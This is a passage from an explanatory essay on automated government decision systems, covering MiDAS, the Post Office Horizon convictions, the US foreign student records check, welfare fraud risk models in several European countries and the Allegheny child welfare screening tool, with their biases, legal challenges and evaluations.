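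Many claimants learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refund, too late to warn anyone. Lawyers for claimants sued in 2015, and Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped the fully automatic findings that year. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the settlement of a federal case, in which the agency agreed to send fraud decisions by post as well as email and to obtain wage records that it could match to a particular week. The plaintiffs' lawyer expected more than 35,000 people to have their fraud findings reversed.

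Compensation took much longer. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action filed in a state court in 2015, sought damages from the state for taking people's money without due process. The state argued that the claimants had sued too late and that the state constitution gave them no right to damages. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court let the case continue, but it ruled that people had only six months from the day the state took their money to make a claim, which excluded those who had missed that deadline. In July 2022 the court held that the remaining claimants could seek damages. The legislature then set aside $20 million to settle the case, as SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reported.

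A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Gretchen Carr, 2024), although the agency had first estimated that automatic findings affected more than 40,000 (*Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, MIRS, 2024). The judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering everything, or more, for the people the Supreme Court's limits allowed them to represent. Four other claimants sued the companies that designed and sold the software, and settled for $180,000 (*4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, InsuranceNewsNet).

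Bridge Michigan reported that the agency paid billions of dollars to fraudsters during the pandemic, and that a later audit identified more than $245 million in possibly improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. The agency has budgeted $78 million to replace MiDAS.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Robodebt and MiDAS made people disprove an agency's calculation. In England and Wales, a rule of evidence put a similar burden on defendants in criminal trials. Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run local branches of the state-owned Post Office. Its accounting system, Horizon, showed shortfalls in their accounts that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them itself. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, according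 to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Convictions rose from about eight a year to more than fifty, and most of the earlier 90 also came after the Post Office started using Horizon.

Until 1999 a statutory provision known as section 69 required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office lobbied against it, the Law Gazette reported. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, proposed repeal in 1997 on the grounds that prosecutions could fail on a technicality and that proving every till or breathalyser worked would be a burden in routine cases. After Parliament repealed the section, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but the evidence of faults was in records held by the Post Office and its supplier,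 Fujitsu, and someone who knew only that the till did not balance could hardly say which document to ask for.

Subpostmasters had complained for years about shortfalls they could not explain, and Post Office staff told many of them that no one else had the problem. In a January 2011 submission about banking and fraud, the solicitor Nicholas Bohm and a co-author raised the legal presumption that computers work correctly with Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had no power to change the law of criminal evidence. More than 500 subpostmasters later sued together, which let them pay experts to examine the Post Office's Horizon accounting system. The decisive finding came in December 2019, when the High Court ruled in their civil case that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. Parliament quashed the subpostmasters' convictions by statute in 2024.

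The Ministry of Justice asked experts for recommendations on the legal presumption that computers work correctly, and these appeared in December 2020 (Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020)). It opened a public call for evidence only in January 2025 (UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025)). The government accepted in its press release that Horizon had proved the presumption flawed (UK government's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*). But the presumption was still in force on 10 March 2026, when Lord Beamish called it an absurdity in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). Another member proposed an amendment to change it, and the minister Lord Stockwood said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion"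 (Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*).

Reformers have to decide how much prosecutors should have to prove about computer systems, and for which systems. Bringing back section 69 unchanged would restore the old burden in routine cases. A narrower rule could require the prosecution to disclose a system's known faults whenever its records are the main evidence of a crime. This disclosure would have helped the subpostmasters most, since many of them had no other way to show that the money had never been missing.

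### A bulk check of foreign students

In mid-March 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security compared about 1.3 million records of foreign students with the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a police database. The American Institute of Physics page *Student Criminal Alien Initiative* reports that the search found about 16,000 matches, which staff cut to about 6,400 by removing false ones. They sent the list to the State Department, which used it to revoke more than 3,000 visas, according to Bloomberg Tax. After the State Department returned the list, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) terminated thousands of records in SEVIS, the government's system for tracking foreign students.

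Removing false matches ensured that the list named the right people, but not that they had done anything that could end their student status. Mshale's *The US government has a new policy* (2025) noted that the database includes people who were arrested but never charged. Akshar Patel, a student in Texas, was on the list because of a reckless driving charge that prosecutors had dropped. Another student had paid $100 after police stopped him for speeding and found that he was not carrying his Ghanaian driving license, according to Documented's *Flawed Data Sharing With FBI Led To Mass Legal Status Revocations*.

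The reason given in the system was "Individual identified in criminal records check and/or has had their VISA revoked." Because of the "and/or," a student could not tell which of the two had happened or which incident to dispute. Four students in Michigan who received this reason said they had never been charged with a crime in the United States (Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE revoking student visas without notice or rationale to universities*). In a 2026 opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia described a student named Bushireddy who had to guess that the problem was a shoplifting charge dismissed two years earlier.

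People handled the list at every stage. Andre Watson, a Homeland Security official, testified that staff had scrutinized each record and that a termination was only a "red flag" for universities to look into. Judge Ana Reyes was skeptical and spoke of "zero due process", according to Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025). She summed up one of the officials' emails as "here are the people" and another as "get rid of them all", according to the transcript, *Patel v. Lyons evidentiary hearing* (2025). The government's lawyer could not tell her the exact scope of the program.

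The government had not announced the check, so no one outside government could have warned about it. Students and universities discovered the terminations as they appeared in SEVIS, and dozens of lawsuits followed. In April, a Georgia court ruled for 133 students. In California, Judge Jeffrey White noted that "the overwhelming majority of courts" had found students likely to win, according to Reason. These early rulings concerned whether to protect students while their cases continued, and they rested largely on regulations that allow ICE to end a student's status only on specific grounds.

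The government began restoring records in late April 2025, and ICE wrote a new policy that listed a revoked visa as a reason to terminate a record. Courts had been able to review ICE's changes to the records, but under existing precedent they generally cannot review the State Department's decision to revoke a visa. A student who loses a visa because of a dismissed charge may therefore be unable to challenge the revocation that ICE can now use to terminate the record.

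## Can welfare fraud be predicted without unfair suspicion?

Robodebt and MiDAS turned mismatches between records into debts or accusations. Agencies use fraud-risk models earlier, to choose whom to investigate. The models score people by how closely they resemble past offenders, and investigators look first at those with the highest scores.

### How a model picks people to check

To build a model, an agency collects the files of past investigations, which record each recipient's details and the outcome. Software finds the combinations of details that were most common in cases where investigators found something wrong, then scores current recipients on them. PS News (2023) reported that Rotterdam trained its model on 12,707 past investigations and used it from 2017 to score about 30,000 people on welfare.

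Because fraud is rare, even a useful model mostly flags honest people. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 recipients commit fraud, and a model flags 1,000 people, including 100 of the 200. The other 900 are innocent. The model still finds five times as many cases of fraud as 1,000 random checks, which would find about 20. A one-in-ten chance of fraud may justify asking for a bank statement, but it is a poor reason to stop someone's payments.

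The 900 may also come mostly from groups that officials already distrusted. For example, two districts might each have 5,000 recipients and 100 frauds. Inspectors are suspicious of the north, so they check 1,500 people there and 500 in the south. They find 30 frauds in the north and 10 in the south. If the developers count everyone unchecked as honest, the north seems to have three times as much fraud. The model then flags more people in the north for inspection, and the results go into the next round of training.

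Training only on people whom inspectors checked would remove this distortion, because the rate is 2% in both districts. But the north would still look worse if inspectors searched harder there or recorded honest mistakes as fraud. Deleting the district from the data may not help either, because other details can stand in for it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives the example of a postal code that correlates with nationality or ethnicity.

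### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the final amount later. It used a risk model to select applications for closer inspection. The model used a few dozen indicators and was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Amnesty International described a feedback loop in which the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often and reinforced that pattern as it adapted. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications without knowing why the model had selected them.

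The Dutch tax authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but it still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). It also used applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud, which the law firm Pinsent Masons notes was unnecessary and prohibited. The Dutch data protection authority called the processing discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

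A harsh repayment rule made the consequences of suspicion much worse. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid all of it, the tax authority decided that they were entitled to nothing and reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, a hypothetical family that received €10,000 towards childcare costing €12,000, but could prove only €1,800 of its own €2,000 share, would have to repay the full €10,000. Parents whom the authority labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence could not get an affordable payment plan.

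Appeals did not help much, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Aleid Wolfsen, who headed the data protection authority, described the court's rulings against parents as "of an unprecedented seriousness" (DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021)).

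Amnesty found that families fell into debt, lost jobs and homes, and broke up. Some children went into care. In September 2026, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* reported that a promised review of all these children's cases was on hold.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the next month. According to BTW Media, a later parliamentary inquiry found failures in the government, parliament and the courts, and traced them to years of increasingly harsh fraud policy.

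The model was only part of the cause. Many parents came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists five practices that can show that officials were biased against a parent:

- stopping the benefit without assessing the individual case;
- demanding too many documents;
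- running a zero-tolerance investigation;
- not asking for information that was missing;
- refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

Officials could do all of this without an algorithm. A fairer model would have spread suspicion more evenly, but the families it selected would still have faced the same repayment rule.

### Compensation that is still unfinished

Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 parents, and the average payment after a full assessment was about €40,400, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to parliament. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, including about €1.7 billion for these payments.

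Parents have also had trouble contesting these decisions. A quick first check turned down 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. Judges ordered the compensation office to decide by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed the date in 14,083 of those cases, or nearly four in five. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalty payments for late decisions no longer gave the office an effective incentive to decide on time.

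More than 20,000 parents had by then claimed for further losses, such as medical costs or the loss of a home. The government aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. Four in five parents choose a foundation called SGH to handle these claims. In September, SGH was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675 (Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026)). By October the government looked likely to miss its target, and the state secretary, Sandra Palmen, said a year's delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026)).

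There is also a dispute over who was a victim. The newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). Some of the disputed cases involve parents whose benefit the authority stopped because, it said, they had not answered its letters. Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the authority's postal records show only that it sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied, and she refused to reassess everyone. Nobody can now reliably tell victims from other parents, because the original files don't record enough of what happened.

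### Why a court struck down SyRI

In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled on System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch system that linked files from several public bodies to find possible fraud. The court tested the SyRI legislation against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Government may interfere with that right for a legitimate purpose, but only if the interference is necessary and proportionate.

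The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose and that government could use new technology for it, but objected to the secrecy. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It also had no duty to tell people that it had analysed their data. Without that information, a person could not dispute a risk report, and the judges could not check whether the interference was proportionate.

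Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The government had used SyRI in areas it regarded as problem districts, so the system could link poverty or a migrant background with fraud. The court held that the legislation breached Article 8 because it had too few safeguards for anyone to check whether this had happened, though the court did not find that it had.

The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case. But the ruling left room for a model that the government explains and lets others test. Dutch agencies continued to profile people, and in May 2026 a state commission on discrimination urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis for such profiling (NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026)).

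### What outsiders found in Rotterdam

Rotterdam paused its welfare fraud model in 2021 after an audit. The auditors found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results, according to the Pulitzer Center, which funded later reporting on the system. The city told journalists that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately (Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

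Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data through freedom of information law. They rebuilt and ran the system, and found that it was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Their finding is stronger evidence than the auditors' warning because the journalists could see how the scores changed with a person's characteristics.

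A high score could lead to a check, but did not in itself cut anyone's benefit. Some people only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home, reportedly searching the laundry and counting toothbrushes to see who lived there. Lighthouse Reports found that small errors uncovered by these checks led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. A check can therefore harm someone who made an honest mistake.

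### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam designed Smart Check to avoid these problems. The model used 15 data points to select new welfare applications for closer investigation, and an employee checked the ones it selected. The city listed the model in a public register and analysed it for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. A council representing welfare clients identified variables that could lead to discrimination, and the developers made changes before the pilot in 2023 (Openresearch.Amsterdam).

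An early version of the model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others. The developers tried to even out the errors by giving some past cases more weight than others in the training data. In the pilot, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. Balancing the groups in past cases does not guarantee balance among new applicants.

The pilot also failed to reduce the number of investigations, one of its main goals. Lighthouse's analysis found that investigations increased and were about as likely to uncover a problem as when caseworkers chose the applications. The city reported positive results on the measures it had chosen. Those measures may have been useful, but a system meant to spare applicants from investigation should also be judged on how many it sends to investigators.

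Investigators looked into only the applications the model flagged, so the developers could count false alarms but not the problems the model missed. The city council, which shared the client council's concerns about bias and personal data, ended the project.

The failure is informative because Amsterdam took more care than most, but one short pilot of one model does not prove that a fair model is impossible.

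### Sweden, Denmark and France

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency began using machine learning in 2013 to choose which claims to investigate, including claims by parents who stay home with a sick child. In 2018 a government inspectorate found that the system did not treat people equally, but the agency disputed the analysis. In 2020 a data protection officer warned that the agency had no legal basis for the profiling, Computer Weekly reported. Journalists later found that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees, and that it was bad at finding men and rich people who had cheated.

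The agency refused to give the journalists its code, its input variables or its recent fairness tests (Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*). Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an investigation in June 2025. The agency withdrew the model during the investigation, and IMY closed the case (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*) without deciding whether the model was lawful.

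Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examined the algorithms used by Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, including their use of information about foreign ties and unusual living arrangements. Amnesty concluded that the agency risks discriminating against migrants, disabled people and people on low incomes. The agency denies this (Hoosen, 2024, *Denmark’s AI-Driven Welfare System raises concerns over privacy and discrimination*). The evidence is weaker than in Rotterdam, where journalists could run the model themselves.

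France has the largest of these systems. Its family benefits fund, CNAF, analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores a month. A low income or unemployment raises the score. Fifteen organisations challenged the algorithm in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more had joined by January 2026 (La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026)). The French rights ombudsman told the court in October 2025 that the algorithm was discriminatory. The claimants also submitted an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, according to the trade union Solidaires, acknowledged discriminatory effects.

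CNAF introduced a new model in early 2026 and describes it as more transparent. It has also set up an ethics committee that includes user associations and outside experts. The claimants welcomed the greater openness but still want the court to ban the scoring. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for all states to prohibit risk profiling in social security.

### Does targeting spare people from checks?

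Agencies argue that they cannot investigate everyone and that a good model leaves most honest people alone. They can be right. In the example at the start of this section, the model finds 100 frauds with 1,000 checks. Finding that many through random checks would take about 5,000, so targeting would spare about 4,000 people a check.

Using a predictive model also concentrates the remaining checks on fewer people. If an agency randomly checks 1,000 of its 10,000 recipients each year, every honest recipient has a one-in-ten chance of being chosen. With a model, most face almost no risk, but an honest single mother whose circumstances keep producing a high score could be investigated every year. The agency could therefore treat her unfairly even while making fewer checks overall.

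The published results give the agencies limited support. Amsterdam's pilot produced more investigations, not fewer. CNAF detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but does not say how much of this the risk score helped find. It also selects files because of data inconsistencies or reports from partner bodies (CNAF (2026)), so the total could rise even if the score did not help detect fraud.

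An agency could test its model by also checking a random sample of recipients. If fraud were no more common among people with high scores than in the sample, the model would be no better than random selection at sparing honest recipients from investigation. The sample would also reveal fraud among people the model scores as low risk, and provide training data that did not depend on earlier suspicion. CNAF's ethics working group discussed the wider use of random selection in November 2025 and concluded that the fund would find that debate hard to avoid (CNAF, 2025).

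## Do risk scores in child welfare help, and can families challenge them?

A fraud model that overlooks a case costs the agency money, but when a child protection agency wrongly dismisses a report, a child may be injured or killed. If the agency follows up a report needlessly, officials question the family at home, and the parents may fear losing their children. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports to follow up. It is the best-known system of its kind in the United States, partly because the county has given outside researchers its data.

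### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania counties must investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse. They can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the tool informs that choice. Allegheny County had this choice for 11,751 of its 15,768 reports in 2017, according to its Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A call screener gathers information, makes a recommendation and runs the tool. A supervisor then decides whether to send an investigator.

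The first version of the tool drew on 21 data sources, including earlier child welfare reports, county jail bookings, and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. For each child, it predicted whether a judge would place the child in foster care within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not. Since late 2018 the tool has predicted only foster care placement.

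To turn these predictions into a scale from 1 to 20, the designers ranked past cases by predicted probability and divided them into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 puts a child among the top 5%, but does not mean that the child is almost certainly in danger. Fewer than half of the children with that score went into foster care, according to a 2018 study by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, one of whom had led the tool's design. The researchers also called the use of 20 groups "not a principled decision", as *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 ACLU audit, noted.

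The county at first overstated the tool's accuracy because of how the developers had split their data for testing. The corrected figure at launch was 70%. This means that if one picks at random a child who later went into foster care and one who did not, the tool gives the first child the higher score 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is therefore not the share of families the tool was right about. The second version reached 76%.

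Risk scores set the default decision about whether to investigate. If any child in the household scores 18 or more and at least one is under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. If no score is above 12 and every child is at least seven, the software selects no investigation (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Supervisors often disagree with the tool. Under the first version, they investigated only 61% of the reports it marked for "mandatory" investigation.

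### When the score on the screen was wrong

For a time after the launch, a fault made some database searches return zero when the county's records held a different value, so some scores were too low and others too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made in 11,802 reports.

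Screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators, who did not see the score, opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Some of the recalculated scores used information that had changed since the call, which may make the screeners look more perceptive than they were, although the researchers thought this had little effect.

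Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high, except in the top band. They investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory and 57% of those the tool had marked mandatory by mistake, so most families flagged by mistake were still investigated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that screeners did well because they could still open the original records and had learned the job without a score. Staff hired later may not have the same skill. Resisting the tool also has a drawback, because people who ignore wrong scores may also ignore accurate ones. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. The county used a similar tool in some of the meetings. The researchers found only two decisions that workers had changed because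 of a high score. Workers tended to dismiss scores they disagreed with, saying the tool gave too much weight to the family's past.

### Does the tool widen the racial gap?

The county already investigated Black children more often than white children before it had the tool. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the score alone had made the decision. They calculated a gap of 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 points for screeners using it. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the work with these results:

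| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The last row assumes an investigation for every child with a score of 15 or more, which would cover 58% of children, more than screeners chose to investigate. The high cut-off for dismissing a report does not explain the gap between Black and white children. The tool marked far fewer children for mandatory investigation, and the gap was still 11.7 points (32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children).

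The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone predicted its target outcomes more accurately than screeners did (51.0% to 46.5%). With the corrected data, it was slightly less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). The researchers concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

Part of the gap in the tool's output comes from scoring households instead of children. The ACLU audit gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the five-year-old, but the eldest child's score puts the whole family under the high-risk protocol. This is more likely in larger families. If each child had an independent 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a family with three children would have a 39% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.85³). Siblings' scores tend to be similar, so the real increase is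 smaller.

The auditors applied the county's rules to data from 2010 to 2014 and found that the protocol would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size, so family size did not account for the difference. One contributor was a variable for whether anyone in the household had ever been on juvenile probation, which was true of 27% of Black households and 9% of others. When the auditors rebuilt the model without the juvenile probation data, its accuracy on the county's own measure fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%.

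An evaluation commissioned by the county reached a more favourable conclusion. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool's launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards. It found that the tool did not increase the share of children investigated, but that investigators more often found a family in need of further help. The racial gap in opening cases narrowed, mainly because the county opened more cases for white children. The study found no evidence that individual screeners became more consistent, which had been one of the county's aims.

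A second commissioned evaluation, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), covered October 2019 to March 2021, when the county was using a later version of the tool. It reports that racial gaps shrank by 32% in investigations, 92% in case openings, and 100% in removals. Only the result for case openings was statistically significant. The period also included the pandemic and other policy changes. Case openings fell by 20% after discretionary reports, but they also fell by 18.4% after reports of abuse, where the tool was not used.

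In a 2023 study, Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan used those abuse reports as a comparison group to separate the tool's effect from other changes, which is a better design than a simple before-and-after comparison. They estimated that the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports from 10.6 points to 1.8. The county describes the study as independent, but Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped to design the tool.

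Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. The audit and the last row of the table describe the scores, while the evaluations compare decisions made with the scores to decisions made without them. Scores can be higher for Black families and still narrow the gap in investigations if they lead screeners to drop some weak reports about Black children and follow up some serious ones about white children.

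In the first two years, the overall gap barely changed, as the table shows. The version in use then also predicted new reports to the hotline. The county dropped that prediction partly because it expected the results to overrepresent Black children. The later studies mostly concern a different model. Together, the studies give little reason to think that screeners with the tool treat Black families worse than screeners without it, but they don't establish how much the treatment improved.

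### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of the Allegheny studies can show whether children became safer, because they rely on the agency's own records. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records instead. They ran a trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county, which Allegheny officials identify as Larimer County. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 after someone had read the allegation aloud; for the rest, the screen showed no score. Households stayed in the same group if they were reported again.

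The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as injuries and emergencies that better care would have prevented, into one index of harm. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injury fell by 21%, from an average of about 0.17 per child to 0.13. All six kinds of visit fell, but none of the decreases was statistically significant alone at the usual 5% level. The researchers chose the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them.

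Teams with the tool investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy, without investigating more families overall or more of the families with high scores. The tool summarised the family's history, which workers otherwise had to look up, but did not use the current allegation. Workers' notes suggest that the summary let them focus more on what had changed since the last report. This is good evidence that a score can help, but not that workers should simply obey it, because in simulations workers with the tool did better than a rule that automatically investigated the highest scores.

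The results on race are much weaker, because the trial included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-average scores, teams that couldn't see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. When teams could see it, the rates were similar, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. The county's summary of its second evaluation lists the trial's reductions in racial gaps as statistically significant. But in a February 2026 version of the paper, Grimon and Mills report that the reductions in racial gaps in harm are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and they trace an earlier, stronger result to a software error.

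It is also unclear how far the trial's results apply to Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. The Colorado teams discussed each report until they agreed, and they could choose whether to consult the score. In Allegheny County, a screener and a supervisor handle the report, and a high score triggers an investigation by default, a rule the trial did not test.

### What a family can contest

A risk-scoring tool that protects children on average can still lead an agency to investigate a family that didn't need it, and the parents have few ways to contest the score.

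The county does not tell parents the score, and the audit cites reports that many families do not know the tool exists. Even the screeners could not explain a score, and some reran the tool with slightly different data to work out what had raised it. The county replies that secrecy protects families, because a score seen only by screeners and their supervisors cannot influence the investigator or the court. The designers have also published the list of variables, and staff can report a score that looks wrong.

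These measures keep a family's score from being carried into later decisions, but a mother cannot learn from a public list of variables that her own file contains a mistake. The reply also depends on the county using the score only at the hotline. In 2019 the county planned to explore giving scores to the managers and supervisors of investigations. In 2024 it reported that investigators still did not see them.

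Critics also object that using public services can raise a family's score. A parent who gets treatment at a public mental health clinic leaves a record that the tool can count, while a parent who pays a private therapist probably does not. The auditors found pairs of people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had such a record, and the record raised the score by as much as three points, which can turn a 15 into an 18 and trigger the high-risk protocol.

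The county says that receiving benefits does not automatically count against a family. Among families receiving benefits, 45% had lower scores than similar families without them, but more than half did not. The tool's second version dropped data on public benefits and most mental health records, but this was because the data had changed format or become unreliable, and the version in use in 2023 again included diagnoses. The county could leave out the mental health data and lose little, since the auditors removed it with almost no loss of accuracy.

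A third problem is that the tool predicts what the authorities will do rather than what parents will do to their children. If officials have been too quick to take children from poor families, the model will rate poor families as dangerous, just as a fraud model can reproduce inspectors' suspicions. *AI Mismatches* (2025) adds that the tool predicts two years ahead, while hotline workers are trying to judge whether a child is safe now.

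The designers chose placement as the outcome to predict because a judge orders it after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, which makes it reasonably independent of the agency. But a judge sees only the families the agency brings to court. Hospital data provide a better test of the score. Children with a placement score of 20 went to hospital for self-inflicted injuries at a rate of 0.65%, compared with 0.03% for those with a score of 1. The score therefore identifies children in serious trouble, though self-harm does not prove that a parent abused or neglected them. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, now says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", which is a broader claim than the county's 2024 description, which refers to a judge ordering the child's removal.

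The last objection is that the investigation begins before any hearing. The county replies that a supervisor decides whether to investigate, that the law already allowed investigations based on a phone call, and that no child goes into foster care without a judge's decision. This reply is convincing, though limited. A hearing before every visit would delay help and could warn an abusive parent, so the Mathews test would probably not require one.

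But most families never get the later hearing. Under the first version, about 9% of investigations of discretionary reports led to the removal of a child within 90 days. In the other 91%, no judge had a removal to review in that time, even if the investigation was based on a mistaken record. A less burdensome safeguard would be to tell parents afterwards which records contributed to a high score and let them correct any errors. This would not undo the investigation, but it could prevent the same error from prompting another.

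### Oregon, federal inquiries and the tools still in use

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) names Oregon among the states then developing or introducing such tools. By June 2022 the state had decided to drop its tool. Grimon and Mills cite this as an example of states holding back over concerns about built-in bias. Their trial suggests that withdrawing a tool can leave children worse off, but it does not show that Oregon's would have had the same benefits, since Oregon used a different system in a different agency.

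Several people or groups filed civil rights complaints about the Allegheny tool in autumn 2022, and the Justice Department was examining whether it could discriminate against families with disabilities, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). In December 2023 the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group that calls such tools "computerized racial profiling", was still citing the department's interest (*The machine has labeled you as high-risk*, 2023). Disability law, unlike due process, lets families challenge the model's use of a diagnosis without first proving what the score did in one family's case.

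Allegheny County has kept the tool. In October 2026 its website still described staff using the score to decide whether to investigate a report, offer services or respond in a less intrusive way. Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties were using similar decision aids in 2024. Allegheny also uses a second model, Hello Baby, to offer early support to families in need. *AI Mismatches* notes that this model can be useful with only moderate accuracy. If Hello Baby selects a family by mistake, the family is offered help it does not need, but a family wrongly flagged by the screening tool may be investigated.

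## Does a human reviewer restore the lost safeguard?

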